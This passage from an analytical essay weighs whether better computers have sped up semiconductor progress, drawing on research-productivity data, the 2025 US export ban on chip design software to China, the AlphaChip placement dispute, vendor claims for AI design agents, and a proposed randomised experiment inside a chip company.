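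Companies' research budgets include computers, but Bloom and colleagues divide spending by wages, not by the price of computing. A million dollars' worth of computers, adjusted for wages, counts as the same effort in 1971 and 2014, although it bought vastly more calculation in 2014. The improvement in computers therefore appears as higher research productivity instead of being subtracted as effort. The economists note that useful ideas from other fields, such as materials science, would also raise measured productivity. The 18-fold decline in research productivity already includes the help from both sources.

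For chip design, a large increase in difficulty is quite believable, even though a factor of 53 million sounds absurd. A chip with 3 million times as many transistors needs at least 3 million times as much computing to simulate every transistor for the same length of time. The corresponding figure for process development is harder to estimate, since engineers there study a few new materials and structures rather than every transistor.

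Comparing chips with other industries doesn't help much either, because the result depends on how one measures progress. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity falls by about 0.2 percent for each one percent of progress in chips, compared with 3.4 percent in the American economy and up to 7.2 percent for corn yields. A supporter of the strong loop might credit computers for the slower decline in chips, since better corn does not help breeders develop still better corn. But if one measures chips by how finely their circuits are drawn instead of by transistors per area, percentage growth over the same period is half as large, and the figure for chips doubles to 0.4. There is no natural way to decide how many doublings of the transistor count correspond to a doubling of corn yields.

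Yudkowsky proposed in 2013 that each side in the debate about AI should write down curves for the return on research investment and say which ones history rules out. For chips, the record of research effort rules out any combination in which *a* is at least as large as *b*, if the estimated growth in effort is roughly right. It does not rule out any value of *a* on its own.

Separating the two exponents would require engineers' computers to get better or worse while the problems stayed the same. In ordinary years, the computers and the problems changed together. The stall in clock speeds was a partial exception, but companies responded by buying more machines and rewriting their software.

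### Claims that progress has sped up

A doubling time that kept shrinking without more research would be strong evidence for a self-sustaining loop. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil put the doubling time for calculation per dollar at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the time he wrote. He described this as double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

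Statistical evidence supports acceleration over long periods. In *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (2011), Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues examined six data series on storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They could reject a constant exponential rate in all six, but could not reject growth with shrinking doubling times.

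Neither result is much evidence for or against a loop in chip making. Much of the acceleration in Kurzweil's figures came before anyone made an integrated circuit, let alone designed one on a computer. His series begins with mechanical calculators and continues through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors, so it mixes progress within each technology with jumps from one to the next. Computing research also grew enormously over the twentieth century. A technology may improve faster when ten times as many people work on it, even if its products don't help them.

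Kurzweil's pattern has not continued either. If the doubling time for computing per dollar fell from three years around 1930 to one year in 2001, and the growth rate kept rising at the same pace, the doubling time should now be about eight months. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) provides a good comparison because it covers the graphics processors on which most AI systems run, with data on GPU models released from the mid-2000s through 2025.

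| Measure | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Calculations per second, 16-bit numbers | 1.43 years |
| Calculations per second, 32-bit numbers | 1.67 years |
| Calculations per second, 64-bit numbers | 2.05–3.79 years |
| Memory size and speed of data transfer | 3.29–3.41 years |
| Price of a processor | 5.03 years |
| Power consumption | 15 years |

For 16-bit and 32-bit calculations, performance grew faster than transistor counts under Moore's Law, but buyers also paid more for each processor. After accounting for the rise in prices, the first two rows imply that calculations per dollar doubled roughly every two to two and a half years. Even Epoch AI's more recent figure of 1.7 years for AI chips is much longer than eight months.

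Part of the increase also came from specialisation. Nvidia added circuits for the matrix multiplications used in AI and gave less priority to 64-bit calculations. Specialising can bring large gains without smaller transistors, but it can't continue indefinitely. Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that a popular estimate called Huang's law exaggerates progress by comparing calculations of different precision. A switch from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers counts as an improvement in speed, even though the shorter numbers are less precise. The resulting rate is nearly double the one they find.

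The move from three-year to two-year nodes in the 1990s is a better case for the loop, because it happened within chip making and raised the growth rate of chip density by half. Flamm credits the joint road map, while the economist Dale Jorgenson attributed the shorter cycle to stronger competition among chip makers. Better computers are a third possible explanation, since the ones engineers used were improving especially fast at the time.

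If better computers had caused the change, however, the interval should have kept shrinking. Suppose a hundredfold improvement in engineers' computers over the previous decade had shortened it from three years to two. Another hundredfold improvement should then have shortened it to about sixteen months. But the interval stayed at about two years until 2014, even though research effort kept rising. A new schedule explains this single change and the long steady period after it better than a feedback loop does, though engineers may still have needed better computers to meet that schedule.

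### Companies that spend to a schedule

Yudkowsky's alternative explanation for the steady curve is that chip makers spend whatever it takes to deliver the improvement everyone expects. Bloom and colleagues did not set out to test this idea, but by their figures, the industry had to increase its research effort by about 14 percent for every doubling of the transistor count to keep doubling it every two years. They also note that research programmes often treat doubling the density as a target.

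Given this explanation, a chip maker in the upgrade test could use much better computers either to move faster on the same budget or to keep to its schedule and spend less. If *a* is 0.5, for example, machines 100 times as powerful would let the company work ten times as fast, or do the same work for about a tenth of the money. A company that cares mainly about the schedule would choose the savings, and an observer who looked only at the doubling time would conclude that computers hardly matter. This is another reason to keep the research budget fixed in the test.

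Spending cannot fully explain the pace, though. Intel's research budget kept growing after 2014, yet its 10-nanometre process was years late. Companies also moved to a faster schedule in the 1990s, so the expected gain was not fixed. The schedule probably smoothed out small variations in difficulty, while large ones still caused delays. This could be tested by comparing spending and actual progress year by year. If companies steer towards a target, they should spend more in years when the problems turn out to be unusually hard. The 18-fold estimate cannot be used for this test because it assumes constant progress.

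Bloom and colleagues suggest that chip research grew so fast because information technology is useful almost everywhere, which made ever better chips worth their rising research cost. If better chips increased sales, and companies used the income to hire more researchers, then chip progress helped fund further progress. Tyler could fairly count this as part of his loop through the wider economy. Chip progress would then have come close to funding the extra research effort it needed, though it would not have sustained itself at constant effort.

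The data do not show how much of the research spending resulted from chip progress. The world economy grew for other reasons too, and governments paid for some of the research. A loop in which chip sales fund more research would also differ from Yudkowsky's, since it depends on what customers do with better chips and would work even if chip engineers designed everything by hand.

### What automated researchers would change

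Between 1971 and 2014, chips became millions of times more complex, but research effort rose only 18-fold, because companies could expand it only by hiring people. If software could do the engineers' work, better chips would directly increase the supply of researchers. Ord points out that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec put this idea into equations long ago. In their models, AI systems that do research speed up Moore's Law, and the faster chips speed up those systems.

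*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyses such loops in a network of research sectors, where progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates an economic loop. Growth in the model accelerates without limit if the two kinds of loop together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, with all software research automated but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the model reaches an infinite value within six years.

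Chip research can be part of a larger acceleration across several fields even if it does not sustain its own. For example, better chips can run more automated software researchers, whose programs can then help chip engineers.

Suppose that automation is limited to the chip industry, with engineers running as software on a fixed number of chips. Suppose also that doubling both researchers and computing would double the growth rate if problems stayed equally hard. Doubling chip speed then doubles both inputs, so the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to chip speed is *1 − b*. The table shows how long ten further doublings would take, starting from a two-year doubling time. At the historical pace, with human effort rising throughout, they would take twenty years.

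| Help from computers, *a* | Rising difficulty, *b* | Ten doublings with constant human effort | Ten doublings with fully automated engineers | Share of engineers' work to automate before progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.21 | 42 years | 3.6 years | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 42 years | 8.3 years | 39% |
| 1 | 1.19 | 42 years | 42 years | No share is enough |

The split between *a* and *b* did not matter for the historical record, but it makes a large difference to how much the industry would gain from automated engineers. The more past progress came from better computers, the smaller that gain would be. If engineers contributed most of the progress, automated engineers that became faster with every chip generation would remove the main constraint. If nearly all of it came from computers, the industry already benefits from each improvement in speed, and rising difficulty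 would still outweigh that benefit.

The last column assumes that automating a fifth of the work gives faster chips a fifth of their full effect on the engineers' contribution. If so, chip research would not accelerate by itself at the 5 percent automation that Davidson and colleagues use for sectors outside software, and its contribution would depend on help from other sectors.

These calculations are probably too optimistic about speed, because they treat all chip research as work for engineers and computers, although wafers still need weeks in the factory. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, but in chip making that automation would have to include the physical experiments.

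Many researchers working at once also can't always replace a few working for longer. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that in the past, a lack of people and money usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing the work. If automation makes research inputs grow extremely fast, that difficulty may matter much more. The historical figures for chips come from an industry whose research effort grew by about 7 percent a year, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if that effort doubled with every generation of chips.

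## What happened when engineers' tools really changed

For about six weeks in 2025, the United States stopped the leading makers of chip design software from selling to China, which amounted to a partial removal test on real engineers. Chip companies have also begun using AI tools that do some of the engineers' work, which is closer to an upgrade test. Both changes affected more than the speed of the engineers' computers, so neither answers Yudkowsky's questions directly.

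### Six weeks of restrictions on design software

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, imposed the restriction through letters requiring a licence for any sale of EDA software to customers in China. Siemens's software division received its letter on 23 May 2025, according to *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*. Cadence's letter had the same date, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025), and Synopsys (2025) announced that it received its letter on 29 May. The three companies control more than 70 percent of the Chinese market, according to China's state news agency, as cited by the Taipei Times (2025).

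According to Caixin Global's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025), by 29 May customers in China could no longer download Cadence's programs or Calibre, Siemens's layout-checking software. The next day Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and refuse new orders. It also closed its support website to Chinese customers.

Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), a law firm's briefing, explains that the letters did not affect programs already installed on customers' machines but barred updates, patches and other services. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. ban on EDA software hits Chinese tech companies hard* (2025), relaying a Financial Times report, adds that companies needed those updates to keep designing chips for manufacture in Taiwan. Some smaller companies used pirated copies anyway.

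Chinese companies responded by testing domestic design software more intensively, according to Tom's Hardware's *Vital chipmaking software access restored to China*. The software was reportedly good enough for 7-nanometre and older processes. TSMC began volume production at 7 nanometres in 2018, so a lasting ban might have set engineers' software back about seven years without slowing their computers.

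The ban ended before that could happen. Some engineers could log in to the Synopsys and Cadence support websites again soon after Presidents Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 5 June. BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July, and Caixin Global's *US Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025) reports that Siemens then restored full access.

The restriction lasted 40 days for Cadence and Siemens and 34 for Synopsys. If it had slowed engineers as much as Yudkowsky expected in the removal test, so that eighteen months' progress took nineteen, they would have lost about two days of progress in 40 days. With a tenfold slowdown, they would have lost 36. Even that would be hard to detect in an industry where most projects finish late, so the episode can't be used to tell whether the loop is weak or strong.

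The best evidence of harm comes from Synopsys, whose chief executive said on its September earnings call that the restrictions had "disrupted design starts in China", meaning the launch of new projects. Reuters reports that the company's shortfall was in its business selling finished circuit blocks, and that problems at a large manufacturing customer contributed to it. Such a ban would affect new projects first, since they need new blocks and licences, while older projects can continue with what they have. But the chief executive was explaining missed sales, and gave no count of delayed chips. Cadence reported that growth elsewhere had more than made up for the restrictions.

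Other controls make the effect even harder to isolate. The United States had been limiting sales of software for the newest type of transistor since August 2022, and in April 2025 it restricted one of Nvidia's AI chips. Some sales also evaded earlier controls. BIS found that Cadence's Chinese subsidiary broke the rules 56 times between 2015 and 2020 by supplying a blacklisted military university under another name. Companies may also have waited rather than reorganise their work, because they expected the ban to end soon. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, thought the ban looked like a negotiating tactic.

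Huawei has been cut off from design software for longer. The first Trump administration put the company on its list of restricted buyers, and by March 2023 Huawei and several Chinese software companies had developed their own tools for 14-nanometre and older chips. Intel had made 14-nanometre chips since 2014, so these tools served a process about nine years old, which is close to Yudkowsky's ten years. However, Huawei had also lost access to TSMC's factories, so its later chips do not isolate the effect of losing design software.

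### Tools that do some of the engineers' work

Yudkowsky contrasted engineers who use computers with engineers who run on them, and engineers who use AI tools fall between the two. If a program takes over a tenth of the engineers' tasks, that tenth speeds up whenever chips do, while people do the rest at human speed. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier feedback loop in which better chips powered better chip design tools. They argue that AI may differ from earlier loops because it substitutes for human researchers on a growing share of tasks.

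AI tools could therefore make computing more valuable to a chip company. Extra machines used to help mainly by running more simulations or finishing them sooner. If they can also do engineering, the company can buy them in place of staff, and the elasticity *a* rises. But AI tools don't fully fit the upgrade test, because they consist largely of new knowledge about how to use the machines, which the sealed boxes were meant to keep out.

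### AlphaChip

The most closely examined case is AlphaChip, a Google program that arranges the largest parts of a chip. These parts, called macros, are finished blocks such as memory arrays, and their positions affect the chip's speed, power use and area. AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and comes to favour those that earn a higher reward.

1. The software divides the chip's area into a grid and groups the many small cells into clusters.
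2. A neural network places the macros on the grid one at a time.
3. A conventional method arranges the clusters around them.
4. The software calculates a cost from the length of the wires, the density of the cells and the congestion of the wiring. A lower cost earns the network a higher reward.
5. The network adjusts its choices and tries again. Google trains it on other blocks first, so that it does not have to learn each new block from scratch.

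In a 2021 Nature article, Google's researchers claimed that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report a comparison in which engineers ranked layouts for 20 blocks of Google's AI chips without knowing where the layouts came from. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied, and it produced the best layout more often than human experts did. Outsiders cannot check this result because the software licences prohibit public comparisons.

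Critics tried to reproduce the method on other circuits. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, found that older methods did better, including simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, used an early version of their work in a harsh review of the Nature article.

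Goldie and colleagues replied that the first test left out the training on other blocks, which they consider the method's main advantage. They said it also used half as many graphics processors and a twentieth as many processes to generate practice layouts, stopped training too early and relied on outdated manufacturing technology. They added that Nature had investigated the complaints and upheld the article. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and Kahng helped develop a method that Goldie and colleagues claimed AlphaChip beat.

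Cheng and colleagues then repeated the test with Google's pre-trained model, more computing power, twice as many training rounds and 7-nanometre circuits. The table shows their results for a small processor that Google had released as a test case, and for a circuit made of four copies of that processor. A lower cost is better.

| Method | Cost, one copy | Hours | Cost, four copies | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
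| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.761 | 55 | 0.707 | 189 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.750 | 11 | 0.693 | 10 |
| Cadence's commercial program | 0.946 | 0.02 | 0.992 | 0.08 |
| Human expert | 1.126 | Not given | 1.233 | Not given |

These times somewhat overstate how slow AlphaChip is. Cheng and colleagues estimated that it ran 2.6 times slower on their equipment than it would have on Google's, and they doubled the number of training rounds. With Google's equipment and the original number of rounds, it would have needed about 11 hours for the small circuit and 36 for the large one, still on far more hardware than annealing used. The scores are also a poor guide to the finished chip. On the small circuit, for example, Cadence's program scored worse than AlphaChip but produced a layout with 21 percent less wire. After completing the layouts with standard software, Cheng and colleagues concluded that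 annealing and human experts both still did better than AlphaChip.

Pre-training helped less than Goldie and colleagues had claimed. In Google's test it cut training from 48 hours to 6, but in the new test it barely changed the training time on the small circuit. It did let AlphaChip handle the four-copy circuit, where training from scratch failed.

Google's repeated use of AlphaChip in its own chips suggests that its layouts are good enough for production. Nothing in the public tests suggests that it gets more out of a given amount of computing than older methods do. The tests also show how much a better algorithm can matter. Cheng and colleagues improved their annealing program until its layouts had scores up to 26 percent lower (lower is better) in the same time with a quarter of the computing. Engineers who got faster computers but kept the old program would have missed that gain.

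A later Google system, AlphaEvolve, changed the circuit itself. It uses language models to propose changes to code, tests the results and builds on the best ones. In 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming AI chip, and that engineers had confirmed the circuit still worked correctly. But Google also acknowledged in its technical paper that the usual design software had found the same saving at a later step. The finished chip may therefore have gained nothing, but the edit shows that an AI system can make an acceptable change to a production design.

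### Faster drafts and accepted designs

Newer tools, often called design agents, write circuit code, run the simulations and correct their own mistakes. Their makers announced large gains in 2026. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, collects several of these vendor claims:

- Cadence claimed up to 10 times higher productivity in selected design and verification tasks.
- Synopsys claimed that engineers could get from a specification to checked circuit code up to 50 times faster in one demonstrated workflow.
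- Cadence also described one checking task that had shrunk from five weeks to less than a day.

Each company chose its own task and standard of comparison, and none of the figures measures the time for a whole chip. Wang is an independent researcher who drafted the paper with AI assistance and ran no experiments on real designs. The paper is useful mainly for its analysis of why producing a draft faster may not mean finishing the chip sooner.

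Wang's main example is a buffer, a circuit that holds data until the next circuit can take it. An engineer asks an AI assistant to remove a slow signal path, and the assistant delays the signal that indicates to the sender whether the buffer has room. The buffer now runs faster and passes its old tests. But if the next circuit suddenly stops accepting data, the signal may reach the sender too late, and the sender may send an item the buffer cannot hold. A test in which data always flows freely will miss the error. If the assistant also wrote the test, it may have made the same mistake there.

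The engineer can accept the change only after testing the buffer with interruptions, and may have to lay out the circuit again to check its timing. Wang therefore proposes measuring the time from a request with fixed acceptance rules until a reviewer accepts the change. In one of Wang's illustrations, writing the design takes 20 percent of this time, so an agent that writes 20 times as fast makes the whole process only 1.23 times as fast. The process could even slow down if agents produce more candidates than engineers and simulators can handle.

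Wang also works through hypothetical scenarios for 2027 to 2031. The next table gives two of them for a chip project that ends with a tested device. Both the current shares of project time and the speedups are assumptions.

| Stage | Share of time now | Speedup, central scenario | Speedup, optimistic scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and circuit code | 15% | 4 times | 8 times |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | 2 times | 4 times |
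| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.25 times | 1.75 times |
| Fabrication, assembly and production testing | 20% | 1.03 times | 1.10 times |
| Testing how the first chips behave | 10% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Whole project, including 3% extra for managing the evidence | | 1.47 times | 2 times |

The project becomes 32 percent shorter in the central scenario and 50 percent shorter in the optimistic one. If the first three stages took no time, the project in the central scenario would still take about 31 percent of its original time, nearly all of it in the factory and the test laboratory. We can apply the same shares to Synopsys's claim. If the first two stages really became 50 times faster and nothing else changed, the project would take 51 percent of its present time.

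Agents might save more time by preventing errors than by writing code quickly. Suppose a second round of masks and fabrication takes five months. A tool that lowers the chance of needing one by 20 percentage points would save a month on average, even if engineers design no faster. Wang makes the same general point but has no data on whether current agents reduce the number of rounds.

### Whether chip projects have become shorter

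According to Wang, there is no comparable public record of how fast engineers have completed accepted changes over the years. Wang also cites a review of research on agile chip design, which relies on short, repeated design rounds. The review found little quantitative support for the claimed benefits of agile design. Chip companies may have such figures but keep them private.

AlphaChip provides a little evidence about the interval between chips. Goldie and colleagues list three generations of Google's AI chips that used its layouts. Google sent them to manufacture thirteen months apart, in August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022, while the number of AlphaChip layouts rose from 10 to 15 to 25. Two intervals are too few for a firm conclusion, and Google may have used the time it saved to make better chips on the same schedule, as Harris expected Intel to do.

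Even if design projects did become shorter, process development would still limit the pace of Moore's Law. Chan and colleagues set hardware aside in their argument partly because hardware improvements usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

### An experiment for a chip company

A large chip company could directly measure whether more computing power speeds up chip design. Its engineers already share a pool of machines, so it could vary how much of the pool each team may use. It could then compare circuit blocks and revisions, since it works on many of these at once, while whole chips are too few and too different to compare.

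1. The company pairs blocks of similar size and difficulty. For each one it fixes the requirements and the tests that the design has to pass.
2. A random draw gives one block in each pair the usual amount of computing and the other twice as much. The company reserves these machines, so that one team's jobs do not delay another's.
3. A second draw decides which teams may use AI agents. The company can then see whether agents work better with more computing.
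4. Reviewers who do not know which group a design belongs to decide when to accept it. The engineers cannot change the tests.
5. The company records the time to acceptance, the hours people worked and any errors it finds later. It also counts designs that never pass, because leaving out the failures would make a tool look faster than it is.

The random draw matters because companies normally give extra machines to their most urgent or difficult projects, so a simple comparison could make computing look useless or even harmful. Random assignment can also correct engineers' impressions of their own tools. Wang cites a randomised study in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025, though that result may not apply to newer tools or to chip design.

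How large the experiment must be depends on the answer. The table assumes that completion times for similar blocks vary by about 30 percent and that the company wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard.

| Elasticity of design speed | Time saved with twice the computing | Designs needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.8% | About 20,000 |
| 0.15 | 10% | About 130 |
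| 1 | 50% | About 3 |

A company could therefore use a handful of blocks to test Harris's belief that design time closely follows computing power. Doubling the computing would make an effect as small as Yudkowsky's practically impossible to detect, but about 1,300 designs in each group would be enough if one group received a quarter of the usual computing and the other received four times the usual amount. Reducing a team's computing could delay a product, but it would also show how well engineers adapt to slower machines, which the removal test depends on. The trial should last at least a year to give them time to adapt.

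Since both groups would work on equally hard designs, the experiment would measure *a* for chip design separately from rising difficulty, which is impossible with historical data. Process development would need a different experiment. The company could randomly assign simulation quotas to teams working on different manufacturing steps, then record how many batches of wafers and how many weeks each team needs to reach its target.
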